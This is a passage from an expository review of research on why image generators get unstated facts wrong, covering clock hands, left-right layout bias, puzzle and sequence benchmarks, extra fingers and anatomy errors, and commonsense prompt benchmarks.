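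Rebules concludes that obvious failures, such as broken anatomy and gibberish text, are becoming less common in the leading image generators. That may well be true, but a preference test is poor evidence for it, because evaluators can prefer a picture with a factual mistake if the other one is ugly, and both pictures can contain the same mistake. In an earlier Everypixel study, from May, four professionals gave GPT Image 2 an average of 9.8 out of 10 for following the prompt. The study had only 34 images across 13 categories, and the score mostly measures whether the images met stated requirements. Rebules also notes that the model is weaker in some crowded scenes.

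Meow Apps, a maker of website plugins, included newer models such as GPT Image 2.6 and Nano Banana 2.1 in an informal comparison from December 2026, *ai image model comparison*. It found that only Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, from 2025, still got words wrong. If current models draw numerals as reliably as words, bad drawing is becoming a less likely explanation for a wrong calendar, at least for a single month with large numerals. Meow Apps also praised Nano Banana 2.1's map of Onomichi, a city in Japan, for looking like a real tourist leaflet, but that doesn't show that the streets are in the right places.

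## Controlled tests of clocks, left-right order and step-by-step sequences

In a controlled test, the researcher keeps the scene the same, changes one part of the prompt and counts the results over many images. A forum post about a bad calendar, by contrast, shows a single result from an unknown model and an undisclosed prompt. Clocks suit controlled tests because researchers can check whether the time is right from the angles of the two hands.

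The prompts in clock tests state the time. They usually leave out how the hands show it. The short hand marks the hour, the long hand marks the minutes, and the short hand moves gradually toward the next numeral as the hour passes. For $h$ hours and $m$ minutes, the angles in degrees, measured clockwise from the 12, are

$$\theta_{\text{hour}} = 30h + 0.5m, \qquad \theta_{\text{minute}} = 6m$$

At 2:35 the hour hand is at 77.5°, a little over halfway from the 2 to the 3, and the minute hand is at 210°, on the 7.

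### The advertising habit behind 10:10

Watch advertisements have commonly shown 10:10 since the 1950s, as Karim, Lützenkirchen and colleagues (2017) report in *Why Is 10 Past 10 the Default Setting for Clocks and Watches*. In the 1920s and 1930s they almost always showed 8:20. Both settings are nearly symmetrical and keep the hands off the logo, but 10:10 looks like a smile and 8:20 like a frown. Forty-six people rated photographs of twenty watches, each shown at 10:10, 8:20 and 11:30. They found the watches more pleasant at 10:10 than at the other two times, although none of them noticed that the pictures showed only three times. They were also less reluctant to buy a watch at 10:10 than at 11:30. Karim and colleagues acknowledge that people may simply prefer lines that point upward.

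A large share of the clock and watch pictures online show the same time, 10:10, and for image generators this matters more than the reason for it. Popular Science's *Why does AI suck at making clocks?* reports that the artist Brian Moore kept getting 10:10 from a generator however specifically he asked for another time. Moore later made AI World Clocks, a website of badly drawn clocks. Language models write the code that draws them, so their misplaced numerals are not evidence about image generators.

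### Four ways to ask for a time

Cazzaniga (2026), in *It's Always 10:10*, measured this habit in 52 generators. Each image had to contain three identical clocks in a row, and the requested times were 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20. There were three scenes: wristwatches, wall clocks and alarm clocks. The description of the scene and the clocks stayed the same, and only the request about the time changed:

- The first version requested no time.
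- The second gave the times in digits.
- The third described the hands in words. For 2:35, the prompt placed the hour hand seven twelfths of the way between the 2 and the 3, and the minute hand on the 7.
- The fourth used the same words and added a reference image, a plain drawing of three dials with the hands in the right places.

All 52 generators received the first version. With no time requested, all three clocks showed 10:10 in 67% of the images. The 20 current generators received all four versions, three times for each scene, with these results:

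| Request | All three clocks correct | All three at 10:10 |
|---|---|---|
| No time | no target | 69% |
| Time in digits | 34% | 21% |
| Hands described in words | 30% | 18% |
| Words plus reference image | 75% | 2% |

The last row covers only 18 generators because the other two do not accept this kind of reference image. For those 18, the reference image raised the share of fully correct images by 37 percentage points over digits (95% confidence interval 28 to 45). Describing the hands did no better than giving the time in digits, and may have done slightly worse. Cazzaniga repeated the test on a second platform with 12 of the same generators, which were stronger on average, and got 54% with digits, 50% with words and 81% with the reference image.

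Including the replication and a pilot, the study covers 1,799 images. Two AI models read every dial without knowing the requested time or which generator had drawn it. They agreed on the category of 96.0% of the dials in the main study, and a third model or Cazzaniga settled the rest. Nobody has yet checked a sample of the agreed readings by eye, so both models could have made some of the same errors. In some images with a reference, the dials came out flatter and plainer, like the drawing. This may have made them easier to draw or read, so the 37 points may include some benefit from simpler clocks.

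The scoring was lenient about the hour hand's position, the least obvious part of the unstated fact. A clock passed if its minute hand was within five minutes of the target and its hour hand within 0.6 of an hour, so an hour hand pointing straight at the 3 would pass for 2:35. It would fail under stricter limits of 2.5 minutes and 0.3 of an hour, which lowered the share of fully correct images to 19% with digits and 17% with words, but only to 69% with the reference image. Some of the drop came from minute hands that were slightly off.

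### A strong prior and a weak link from words to angles

The description states the unstated fact by giving the position of each clock hand, so it should have helped if the generators had failed only because they lacked that fact. The learned prior may instead be so strong that the request has little effect, or the generators may be bad at turning words into positions.

The results for individual generators suggest that both problems exist and that a generator can have one without the other. When the prompt gave no time, Seedream 5 Pro set 24 of 27 dials to 10:10. Despite this strong prior, it got all nine images right when the prompt gave the times in digits. Ideogram 4.5 had a weak prior, setting only 6 of 27 dials to 10:10, yet it got none of the nine images right with digits and seven right with the reference image. Three images per scene is a small sample, but both generators showed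 the same pattern in the larger replication.

In other generators, the prior seems to have overridden the prompt entirely. MAI Image 2.5 and two Flux.2 models, Max and Pro, drew all their clocks at 10:10 whether the prompt gave digits, a description or no time. With the reference image, MAI Image 2.5 got all nine images right, while the two Flux.2 models got three and four. Across the 20 current generators, 309 of 540 dials were wrong when the prompt gave digits, and 136 of those showed 10:10. The prior, at least in this obvious form, therefore accounts for fewer than half of the errors.

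In six of the pilot's images, the generator wrote the requested time as text on the dial, for instance in the date window, but left the hands at 10:10.

Some current generators can turn a written time into the right clock-hand angles. OpenAI's GPT 2.5 Flare and GPT 2.5 Sunburst drew every requested time correctly from text alone, on both platforms. They may have computed the hand positions in text before drawing, but Cazzaniga could not check this without access to the steps between prompt and picture.

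In *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding*, Güzelant, Sunagad and colleagues (2026) tested the link from words to angles more directly. They requested 960 clocks from Stable Diffusion 2.1, an old open generator. Fewer than 1% had both hands within 6° of the right position. Neither better-worded prompts nor further training on clock pictures with the time given in words helped.

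They then supplied the angles as numbers. For each hand, the system calculates the sine and cosine of the angle, so that 359° and 1° get similar values. A small trained network turns these values into one extra token for each hand and adds both tokens to the prompt before the text encoder processes it. After training with these tokens, the same generator got between 63% and 78% of the clocks right, depending on which of three AI models read the clocks. Human readers judged 75% of a smaller sample to be right.

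The old generator could therefore learn to draw a clock showing almost any time if it received the angles in a usable form. Güzelant and colleagues also restricted each token's influence during training to the part of the picture that contained its hand, which explains part of the gain. Accuracy was about 10% without this restriction, and below 1% when they entered each angle as a plain number without the sine and cosine.

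Four unmodified generators showed the same weakness with fractions of round objects, such as three quarters of a pizza. They came within 0.10 of the requested fraction about 20% of the time, roughly what they would have scored by always drawing half.

### The first-named thing goes on the left

The order of words in a prompt can also affect a layout that the prompt doesn't specify. In *Order Is Not Layout*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that generators tend to put whatever the prompt names first on the left, which they call order-to-space bias. If the prompt is "a cat is standing and a dog is standing", either arrangement is acceptable, so the bias only makes the pictures less varied. It causes errors when the real world fixes the positions. In a car, the brake pedal is to the left of the gas pedal. The prompt "gas pedal and brake pedal in a car" doesn't state this, and it names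 the gas pedal first, so the bias favors the wrong arrangement.

To measure the bias, they collected 400 pairs of things with a fixed left-right arrangement, from areas such as vehicle controls, keyboards, musical instruments and maps. Each pair had two prompts that differed only in the order of the names. The aligned prompt named the thing that belongs on the left first ("brake pedal and gas pedal"), and the reversed prompt named it second. A vision-language model, which can answer questions about pictures, judged which thing was on the left in each generated picture. Its judgments agreed well with human labels (Cohen's kappa 0.81).

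Nine generators got between 79.5% and 93.6% of the aligned images right, but only 14.1% to 28.2% of the reversed ones. The high scores on aligned prompts are weak evidence of knowledge, because a generator that always put the first-named thing on the left would score 100% on aligned prompts and 0% on reversed ones, an average of 50%. A generator that always used the real layout would score 100% on both. The nine generators averaged between 47% and 56%, so the real positions of things had hardly any influence on what they drew.

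Zhang and colleagues trace the bias to captions. They examined about 33,000 pictures from two large web collections whose captions named two things that stood clearly side by side. The first-named thing was on the left in 89.2% of the pictures from one collection and 87.2% from the other, presumably because English speakers describe a picture in the direction they read. A generator trained on such captions learns to put the first-named thing on the left, which is usually right for photographs, and applies the same rule to pedals.

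The bias takes effect very early in image generation. The researchers swapped the two names in the prompt partway through denoising in FLUX-dev, an open image generator. About a quarter of the images followed the new order when the names were swapped at the first step, but only about 2% did when they were swapped at the fifth. This fits the usual account of diffusion, in which the first steps set the layout and later ones fill in detail.

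It also suggests a remedy of withholding the names until the layout exists. The researchers started with a neutral prompt such as "two people in a park" and switched to "a man and a woman in a park" at the second step. On their scale, 0 means the first-named person appears equally often on either side, and 100 means always on the same side. The switch lowered the score from 85–90 to 16–22. They tried this only on pairs with no correct arrangement, so it is unclear whether it would put the pedals in the right places.

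Their other remedy was to train the generators further on 2,000 captioned pictures, each paired with its mirror image under the same caption. Accuracy on reversed prompts roughly doubled, from 24.7% to 49.3% for FLUX-dev and from 28.2% to 57.7% for Qwen-Image, while accuracy on aligned prompts rose slightly. A generator cannot learn from mirrored pictures which side the brake is on, because they show every arrangement both ways. Yet average accuracy over the two kinds of prompt rose from 52% to 66% for FLUX-dev and from 55% to 71% for Qwen-Image. The most likely explanation is that both generators already had some knowledge of the real layouts, and word order had been overriding it.

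The nine generators date from 2025 or earlier, and their successors may do better. Some of the pairs may also have been ambiguous. For example, anatomy was one of the subject areas, and the left hand of a person facing the viewer appears on the right of the picture.

### Four moments in one picture

In a sequence of events, each picture also has to be consistent with the one before it. If someone pours milk from a bottle into a glass, the glass should become fuller and the bottle emptier. *Can Image Models Imagine Time?* (Wu and Huang, 2026) introduced ImageTime, a benchmark of 750 such tasks. The generator has to produce one image with four panels that show the starting state, the beginning of the action, a middle stage and the result. An automatic judge, GPT-5.5, scores the image from 0 to 10 on up to 24 criteria, such as whether objects keep their identity and whether each change has a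 visible cause.

GPT Image 2 had the highest average, 7.86, followed by Nano Banana 2 with 7.45 and Seedream 5.0 Lite with 7.16. FLUX.2 Pro scored 6.10, and three open generators scored about 5. SDXL, from 2023, scored 1.57, mainly because many of its images lacked four usable panels. Tasks set in kitchens and elsewhere in the home were among the easier ones. Tasks that depended on exact quantities, or on an action being blocked, were harder.

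Even the best generators made typical mistakes, such as drawing the same stage twice, showing the result before the action that causes it, or leaving the bottle as full as before. Each panel could look fine by itself, so Wu and Huang found these mistakes only by comparing the panels. Weaker generators did reasonably well on visual quality but much worse on motion, order and cause.

These scores only partly measure knowledge of unstated facts. The prompts describe the four stages in detail, so a missing stage is a failure to follow instructions. It is also impossible to tell from an average of 7.86 how many sequences were free of mistakes. The ranking may favor GPT Image 2, because the judge comes from the same company and because Wu and Huang tried the tasks out on GPT Image 2 and repaired 170 of them before the test. Any such advantage seems too small to explain the gap of more than two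 points between GPT Image 2 and the open generators, but it may explain the gap of 0.4 between first and second place.

### Right in every part and wrong as a whole

Puzzles are a purer test of whether the parts of a picture fit together, because a program or a strict set of rules can often check the answer. In *GenPuzzle* (Zhao, Song and Wang, 2026), a generator receives a picture of a puzzle with an instruction, and has to return the picture with the solution drawn in. The benchmark has 2,005 puzzles in 12 categories. The unstated part is the solution, which follows from the rules and the starting picture. These are some of the scores, out of 100:

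| Category | Seedream 5.0 Pro | Nano Banana 2.0 | GPT Image 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 96.15 | 72.22 | 60.26 |
| Board games | 66.69 | 44.60 | 42.03 |
| Beginner mazes | 33.33 | 29.68 | 29.68 |
| Matchstick equations | 10.67 | 3.00 | 0.33 |
| Spatial construction | 2.07 | 17.26 | 13.69 |
| All 12 categories | 40.57 | 32.37 | 29.41 |

The best generator on Sudoku was thus the worst on spatial construction. There were only 78 Sudoku puzzles, each with four rows and four columns. A language model can solve such a puzzle in text and write the answer as a short list of digits, so the generator only has to copy the digits into the right cells. A path through a maze or an arrangement of shapes is much harder to put into words. This explanation would fit the results for clocks, where a drawing helped and a description did not, but Zhao and colleagues didn't test why the scores differ.

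The matchstick puzzles show how requirements can conflict. The player has to move a set number of sticks to make an equation true. The generators often made the equation true by adding or removing sticks, or made a sensible-looking change that moved the wrong number.

Sudokus help explain how a picture can look right everywhere and still be wrong. In a standard Sudoku, each digit from 1 to 9 appears exactly once in every row, column and three-by-three block. In *Spatial Reasoning with Denoising Models* (2025), Wewer, Pogodzinski and colleagues trained a diffusion model on pictures of correctly solved Sudokus in handwritten digits, then gave it partly filled grids to complete. On hard puzzles, which had few digits filled in, its digits looked like real handwriting, but almost 0% of its completed grids followed the rules.

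Good handwriting does very little to satisfy those rules. Nine perfectly drawn digits chosen at random make a valid row with probability

$$\frac{9!}{9^9} \approx 0.0009$$

or about once in 1,070 attempts, and a valid grid needs nine such rows that also agree with the columns and blocks. Training hardly rewards the difference. It penalizes error pixel by pixel, and Wewer and colleagues argue that a model can keep this penalty fairly low by drawing convincing digits without having learned how they constrain each other. An ordinary diffusion model also works on all the cells at once, so while it is choosing one digit, the others are still partly noise. Wewer and colleagues got more than 50% of the hard puzzles right by having the model finish some cells before others.

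Erbach, Narnhofer and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Generate in the Right Order*, went further with a generator that fills in a Sudoku a few cells at a time. They left the generator unchanged and trained a second, small network to choose which cells to fill next. The small network could also erase cells, so that the generator would draw them again later with more of the grid in place. Its only reward in training was for a finished grid that obeyed the rules. The share of hard puzzles solved depended heavily on these choices:

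| How the system chose cells | Hard puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Random order | 4.5% |
| Most certain cells first | 41.0% |
| Learned order | 56.6% |
| Learned order, nine random erasures | 62.7% |
| Learned order, nine learned erasures | 96.7% |

The generator was the same throughout, so it had evidently learned enough about Sudoku to choose the right digit when the surrounding cells gave enough information. It failed because it settled on digits too early and could not change them. A person solving a Sudoku in pencil starts where the answer is clear and erases mistakes. Comparing the generator with and without the second network is slightly unfair to the unassisted version, because the second network learned from a program that checks the rules, but that network never drew a digit itself.

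This suggests another way a generator can have a fact without applying it. It may have learned how the parts of a picture depend on each other, yet settle some parts before generating the others. The same could happen with the dates on a calendar page.

The gains were much smaller for general pictures. Erbach and colleagues applied the method to MaskGen, a text-to-image model, and tested it on GenEval, a benchmark of short prompts that state the objects, counts, colors and positions. With learned order and four erasures, the overall score rose from 37.3% to 42.6%, and the score for drawing the right number of objects rose from 21.3% to 31.9%. A program can easily check a finished Sudoku, which makes it easy to train a network to prefer correct ones, but few of the unstated facts in an ordinary picture can be checked this way.

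## Experiments on wrong numbers of fingers and other body parts

A program can count the fingers on a clearly visible hand, and researchers have used this to study why generators draw too many. The error also matters outside research. After a magnitude 6.8 earthquake in Tibet, a picture of a boy trapped under rubble spread widely online. A hand that seemed to have six fingers was a key clue that the picture was generated, as Wang, Peng and colleagues (2025) recount in *HandEval*.

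Image generators get hands wrong more often than other parts of the body. *ArtifactLens* (2026) lists the most common defect labels in five collections of generated pictures, and a hand defect comes first in all five. Many of these defects don't involve a wrong count. Wang and colleagues distinguish six kinds, such as fused fingers and wrong proportions, and only missing and extra parts affect the count.

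### An early explanation from training photographs

When DALL-E 2 was still current, a common explanation for wrong finger counts was the training pictures. An article in The Conversation pointed out that hands in photographs are often small, holding objects or partly hidden. A generator therefore has trouble linking the word "hand" to a shape with five fingers, and captions rarely help.

If this were the whole explanation, a model that saw only large, fully visible hands should get the number of fingers right. Aithal, Maini and colleagues came close to testing this in *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation* (2024). They trained a diffusion model on 5,000 clear photographs of hands against a white background, without captions. Some of the hands it generated had six to eight fingers. Of the generated hands that the researchers labeled by eye, 88 had five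 fingers and 40 had more or fewer.

Some training photographs may have shown fewer than five fingers because the people in them were opening and closing their fingers, so the model could have copied missing fingers but not extra ones. Small and hidden hands may still make errors more frequent in generators trained on pictures from the web, but extra fingers also appear when the training pictures contain no such hands.

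### Values between the valid ones

Aithal and colleagues propose a different cause, which they call mode interpolation. A mode is a peak in the training data, where many similar examples cluster. A model can generate samples that fall between these peaks, even where the training data has no examples.

They showed this first with plain numbers. The training data were 50,000 numbers clustered around 1, 2 and 3, with a standard deviation of 0.05 in each cluster. A value of 1.5 is ten standard deviations from the nearest peak, so it practically never occurs. The researchers trained a diffusion model on these numbers and used it to generate 100 million new ones, some of which fell in the gaps between clusters.

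A simpler case with only two equally likely values, 1 and 2, helps to explain this. Late in denoising, the input $x$ is roughly the clean value $x_0$ plus a little noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The best prediction of the clean value is then

$$E[x_0 \mid x] = 1 + \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(x-1.5)/\sigma^2}}$$

For $\sigma = 0.1$, the best prediction is 1.007 for an input of 1.45 and 1.993 for an input of 1.55. The prediction rises by almost 1 while the input rises by only 0.1, and this jump gets steeper as the noise shrinks. Neural networks tend to learn a smoother version of such a jump. If the learned curve rises gently from 1 to 2, the network predicts values near 1.5 for a range of inputs. A sample in that range gets only a weak push toward 1 or 2, and may end up at a value that never occurred in training.

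For data this simple, the exact function is known, so Aithal and colleagues could compare it with the one the network had learned, which was smoother. When they generated numbers with the exact function instead of the network, none fell in the gaps. This is good evidence for the mechanism, because the rest of the procedure stayed the same.

The errors also became rarer with more training data and more denoising steps. They were also less common between peaks that were farther apart. When the researchers moved the third peak from 3 to 4, far fewer samples fell between the second and third peaks than between the first and second.

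### Duplicate shapes in a data set without any

The next experiment, Simple Shapes, used small black-and-white pictures divided into three columns. A triangle could appear only in the first column, a square only in the second and a pentagon only in the third, each with probability 0.5, so no picture contained the same shape twice. Aithal and colleagues trained a diffusion model on 5,000 of these pictures, and about 5% of the pictures it generated broke the rule, for example by showing two squares.

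A program drew all the training pictures, and none of them contained a duplicate, so the model cannot have copied the error. A generator trained on the web may have learned wrong finger counts from four-fingered cartoon hands or from six-fingered hands drawn by other generators. The experiment also rules out captions and hidden objects as causes, and the rule is very simple.

It is less clear that the duplicates come from interpolation. Averaging a picture with a square at the top and one with a square at the bottom gives two gray squares, not two complete ones, so the researchers looked for interpolation inside the network. They plotted the activity of its narrowest layer in two dimensions, and the pictures with two squares fell between those with one square at the top and those with one at the bottom. The plot was made with t-SNE, which can distort distances, so this is weaker evidence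 than the experiment with numbers. The researchers think extra fingers arise in a similar way, but they did not trace this inside the network trained on hands.

### Local drawing and early mistakes

*An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (2024) examines small networks trained on pictures of clothing, which sometimes draw garments with the wrong number of sleeves or legs. It attributes these mistakes to a lack of coordination between distant parts of the picture. Late in denoising, each part depends only on a neighborhood of less than about five pixels, so the network draws a sleeve or a pant leg without information about how many there already are. The theory closely predicted what individual trained networks would draw from a given starting noise, including these mistakes.

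These networks are convolutional, so two parts of a picture can affect each other only if they are close enough together. Many larger generators also use attention, which lets distant parts affect each other directly, so the explanation applies less well to them.

Attention may also cause errors. Oorloff, Yacoob and Shrivastava (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Adaptive Attention Modulation*, suspect that attention in the early steps can strengthen a blob that should have faded, which then grows into an extra finger. They repeated the experiments with shapes and hands, adjusting how widely each part of the picture spread its attention during generation and adding fresh noise to suspicious patches. Faulty pictures fell from 7.8% to 1.1% for shapes and from 22.1% to 9.2% for hands, without retraining the generator. However, the method relied on a detector, which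 generators normally lack, to compare the unfinished picture with the training pictures.

Experiments by Aithal and colleagues also suggest that some errors start early. A diffusion model predicts the finished picture at every denoising step, and these predictions varied more for pictures that turned out faulty. For shapes, the difference was clearest when 70% to 85% of the steps remained. The researchers could remove 80% of the faulty hands while keeping 81% of the good ones by discarding those with the most variable predictions. In their labeled sample, this would reduce the share of faulty hands from 31% to about 10%.

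The explanations are compatible. A blob that should have faded could be an in-between case produced by smoothing, and later steps that work locally would then turn it into a convincing finger.

### Counting errors under different drawing procedures

Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Counting Hallucinations in Diffusion Models*, measured such errors more systematically. They built three sets of training pictures with strict rules about numbers:

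- ToyShape has 30,000 pictures of triangles, squares and pentagons, with at most one of each.
- SimObject has 30,000 realistic computer renderings of mugs, apples and clocks on a wooden table, again with at most one of each.
- RealHand has 5,050 photographs of hands, all with exactly five fingers.

Every picture in the first two sets contains at least one object. RealHand also avoids the problem of half-closed hands, so here a missing finger is as clear an error as an extra one.

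A generated picture has a counting error if it is clear enough to count and the number of some object never appears in the training set. For hands, that means any number of fingers except five. Blurred or badly deformed hands go into a separate category. One trained program filters out these unusable hands, and another counts the fingertips on the rest. In a check of 500 pictures, the first program matched human judgment more than 96% of the time and the second more than 99%. The method misses some anatomical errors, such as a hand with two thumbs and three other fingers.

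The researchers then varied the solver, the numerical procedure that turns the network's predictions into denoising steps. A second-order solver follows the predicted path more accurately than a first-order one for the same number of steps, but needs more computation. The original method, DDPM, takes 1,000 steps and adds a little fresh noise at each. These are the percentages of all generated pictures, starting from ordinary random noise:

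| Solver and steps | ToyShape, wrong count | SimObject, wrong count | RealHand, wrong count | RealHand, unusable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order, 25 | 3.47 | 9.95 | 12.95 | 18.06 |
| First-order, 50 | 2.79 | 9.27 | 13.85 | 12.51 |
| First-order, 100 | 2.32 | 8.90 | 14.55 | 10.63 |
| Second-order, 25 | 3.81 | 8.19 | 14.48 | 9.33 |
| Second-order, 50 | 2.86 | 7.95 | 15.99 | 7.22 |
| Second-order, 100 | 2.24 | 7.89 | 15.43 | 8.94 |
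| DDPM, 1,000 | 0.64 | 4.99 | 10.75 | 2.39 |

More steps reduced counting errors for shapes and objects but seemed to increase them for hands. Much of the increase arose because more steps left fewer hands too deformed to count, and some of the newly countable hands had the wrong number of fingers. Among countable hands, the first-order solver's error rate barely changed, at 15.8% with 25 steps, 15.8% with 50 and 16.3% with 100. Fu and colleagues instead suggest that extra steps may amplify local inconsistencies in complicated pictures.

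DDPM did best on all three sets, with 11.0% of countable hands wrong. The fresh noise it adds at each step may let the model undo an early mistake, much as erasing cells helped the Sudoku generator. But DDPM also took at least ten times as many steps as the other solvers, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the noise from that of the extra steps.

Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a popular measure of picture quality, compares the overall statistics of generated pictures with those of real ones. It closely tracked the share of unusable hands. For RealHand, however, a better FID tended to go with more counting errors, so a developer who relied on it could make finger counts worse without noticing.

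Fu and colleagues also tested Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a text-to-image model trained on a very large set of images. They generated 5,050 hands from ten prompts, nine of which asked for visible or spread fingers without giving a number. They counted only hands with six or more fingers as errors, because they could not inspect the training data, and in real photographs a finger can easily be hidden but an extra one hardly ever appears. The number of steps and the type of solver affected this model much as they affected the model trained on RealHand.

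To reduce the errors, they had the model generate an outline mask of the hand together with the picture. A mask shows the number of fingers much more simply than a photograph does. With the second-order solver and 50 steps, counting errors fell from 15.99% to 9.66%, although FID got worse. The masks came from the same photographs, so they added no new examples of hands, but the model with masks trained for longer, which may explain part of the gain.

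Masks were less reliable with a larger model, Stable Diffusion 1.5. After further training on RealHand, it drew almost no unusable hands but drew the wrong number of fingers in about a third of its pictures. With the first-order solver, masks lowered this error rate from 33.6% to 28.4% at 25 steps but raised it from 36.3% to 41.5% at 100 steps.

### Anatomy errors in pictures of people

Tests of text-to-image generators usually cover the whole body. In *Evaluating and Predicting Distorted Human Body Parts for Generated Images*, Ma, Cao and colleagues (2025) gave 500 prompts about people to four generators, including Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1-dev. A detector they trained found a distorted body part in nearly half of the pictures. An expert who checked 50 pictures from each generator agreed with the detector nearly 80% of the time.

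*Anatomically Plausible Human Image Generation via Synthetic Localized Preferences* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) introduced HAF-Bench, which also has 500 prompts, 100 for each of five subjects: basic anatomy, meaningful hand gestures, contact between body parts, contact with objects, and full-body poses. An automatic judge, Gemini 3 Pro, marks a picture as faulty only if it has a severe and obvious error, such as a sixth finger, fused fingers or a collapsed face. Eleven people also rated the pictures, and the judge agreed with them in 82% of cases.

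The researchers used HAF-Bench to test a new way of training generators on anatomy. They started with generated pictures of people that human annotators had approved. For each picture, they made a second version with an error in one place, either by redrawing a region such as a hand or by altering the skeleton that guided the pose. The annotators kept 10,652 pairs. The pictures in each pair differ mainly in anatomy, whereas two separately generated pictures also differ in lighting, clothing and much else.

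Training then compares the generator's denoising error $L$ on the good and the bad picture with the error $L_{\text{ref}}$ of the unmodified generator:

$$\delta = \big(L_{\text{ref}}^{\text{good}} - L^{\text{good}}\big) - \big(L_{\text{ref}}^{\text{bad}} - L^{\text{bad}}\big)$$

A positive $\delta$ means the generator has improved more on the good picture than on the bad one. Training minimizes $(\delta - \tau)^2$, where $\tau$ is a small target, because pushing $\delta$ ever higher made the pictures worse overall. Errors in the altered region count 11 times as much as errors elsewhere, so a small error such as a sixth finger has more weight than in ordinary training.

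These are the shares of faulty pictures before and after this training:

| Generator | Rated by | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | Automatic judge | 41.7% | 28.9% |
| FLUX.1-dev | People | 45.2% | 26.8% |
| SDXL | Automatic judge | 87.3% | 76.4% |
| SDXL | People | 97.5% | 85.7% |

Training FLUX.1-dev on the good pictures alone lowered its error rate only from 41.7% to 39.1%. Li and colleagues also tried pairs of separately generated pictures, ranked by a scoring model, but the error rate barely fell, to 41.5%. A standard preference method lowered the rate to 29.3% with the matched pairs. FLUX.1-dev seems to have improved much more from direct contrasts between a correct body part and a wrong one than from more pictures of correct bodies.

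The rates depend heavily on the prompts. On 1,250 descriptions of scenes such as dance and acrobatics from another data set, the same judge found errors in 22.3% of FLUX.1-dev's pictures before the training and 17.6% after it. Both generators are also old. The newer one, FLUX.1-dev, dates from 2024. More recent generators probably do better, but there is little evidence. *SalArt-VQA* (2026), which collected generated pictures with obvious defects, found the fewest structural defects in photorealistic pictures from Google's Imagen 4. The defects it collected from Midjourney were mostly in hands and limbs. These observations describe only the paper's own pool of pictures, so they don't give an error rate for either generator.

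### Numbers that the prompt requests

Drawing five fingers on a hand is a different task from drawing four apples when the prompt says "four apples". A generator's learned prior can help with fingers because hands have five, but the number of apples varies from picture to picture, so the generator has to take it from the prompt.

In the 2024 paper *Evaluating Numerical Reasoning in Text-to-Image Models*, Kajić, Wiles and colleagues introduced GeckoNum, a benchmark of 1,386 prompts about quantities. They tested 12 generators and had people count the objects in the pictures. The best generator, DALL-E 3, drew the exact number requested 45.2% of the time. On the simplest prompts, it was right 94% of the time for one object, 76% for two, 67% for three and 44% for four. When asked for ten objects, it usually drew more.

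These generators are out of date, but their scores suggest that adding "with five fingers" to a prompt would not have reliably corrected the number of fingers at the time. In a more recent example from HAF-Bench, the generators could draw a realistic hand after the anatomy training but still show the wrong gesture for a prompt about counting to five.

### Whether a wrong finger count shows missing knowledge

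Any capable language model can state that a human hand has five fingers. Some models that interpret pictures even seem to rely on this fact more than on the picture. *CDH-Bench* (2026) describes a vision-language model that was shown a person with six fingers on one hand and repeatedly answered that both hands had five. Ma and colleagues saw GPT-4o make the same mistake. Difficulty detecting small details could also explain these errors, but neither case suggests that the model lacked the fact.

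Missing knowledge is therefore an unlikely cause of a sixth finger when the generator contains such a language model. The knowledge may still not affect the image, because nothing in a prompt such as "a woman waving" specifically leads the text encoder to include the number of fingers in its output.

The models trained only on pictures of hands have no language model, and their training did not include the fact in words that a hand has five fingers. They still learned a good deal about the number, as more than 80% of the countable RealHand pictures had five fingers. With the same trained network, 17.2% of countable hands were wrong using the second-order solver and 50 steps, compared with 11.0% using DDPM. At least some of the errors therefore come from the procedure that turns the network's predictions into a picture.

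One could reasonably describe the errors that remain with DDPM by saying that a network with a smoothed version of the training data has not fully learned that hands have five fingers. This gap differs in kind from not having learned that cherry trees are bare in winter. The generator can directly draw what the words "bare branches" describe, but when given the words "five fingers", it still has to fit exactly five onto one hand.

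## Benchmarks whose prompts leave out the deciding fact

To measure how often a generator gets unstated facts wrong across many subjects, researchers write a large set of prompts and mark every picture by the same rule. For each prompt, they choose a fact that would be visible in a picture, word the prompt to imply that fact without stating it, and record separately what a correct picture must show. The generator receives only the prompt. A person or an automatic judge, usually a vision-language model, then compares the picture with the recorded answer.

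The prompts are the hard part to write, because a prompt that gives away the answer only tests whether the generator follows instructions, and if a prompt allows more than one answer, a correct picture can count as wrong. The method also can't test facts that aren't visible in a picture. For example, milk left out of the fridge for a few days turns sour but looks much the same in a photograph.

### Paired prompts in Commonsense-T2I

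Fu, He and colleagues (2024) wrote 150 pairs of prompts for *Commonsense-T2I Challenge* that differ by only a few words but require contrasting pictures. One pair is "a lightbulb without electricity" and "a lightbulb with electricity", and the unstated answers are that the first bulb is unlit and the second is lit. Another pair describes a birthday cake before and after making a wish, so the candles should be burning in the first picture and out in the second.

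About a third of the pairs concern physical laws and 30% concern human practices. The rest are about everyday items, animal behavior and biology, such as oak trees having no leaves in winter. The researchers got ideas from GPT-4 but wrote the final prompts and answers by hand. They also estimated how many of ten pictures ought to show the expected result, and dropped any item below seven. This step was necessary because some implications don't always hold. A man at a wedding usually wears a suit and looks cheerful, but a picture of a gloomy guest in a sweater would not be false.

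A pair counts as correct only if both pictures are. Let $f_{ij}$ be 1 if picture $i$ fits description $j$, and 0 if it doesn't. The pair scores 1 if

$$f_{11} + f_{22} - f_{12} - f_{21} = 2$$

and 0 otherwise. Each term is 0 or 1, so the sum reaches 2 only when each picture fits its own description and neither fits the other one. The researchers generated each pair four times, and a generator's final score is the average over all pairs.

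The rule makes the test much stricter than marking single pictures. If a generator gets each picture right with probability 0.7, independently of the other, it gets a pair right with probability

$$0.7 \times 0.7 = 0.49$$

Uneven accuracy lowers the pair score further. A generator that draws the lit bulb correctly 95% of the time and the unlit one 45% of the time also averages 70%, but it gets only 43% of the pairs right. One that always draws a lit bulb gets half the single pictures right but none of the pairs. Scoring by pairs therefore prevents a generator from scoring well through its learned prior alone, as the reversed prompts did in the test with car pedals.

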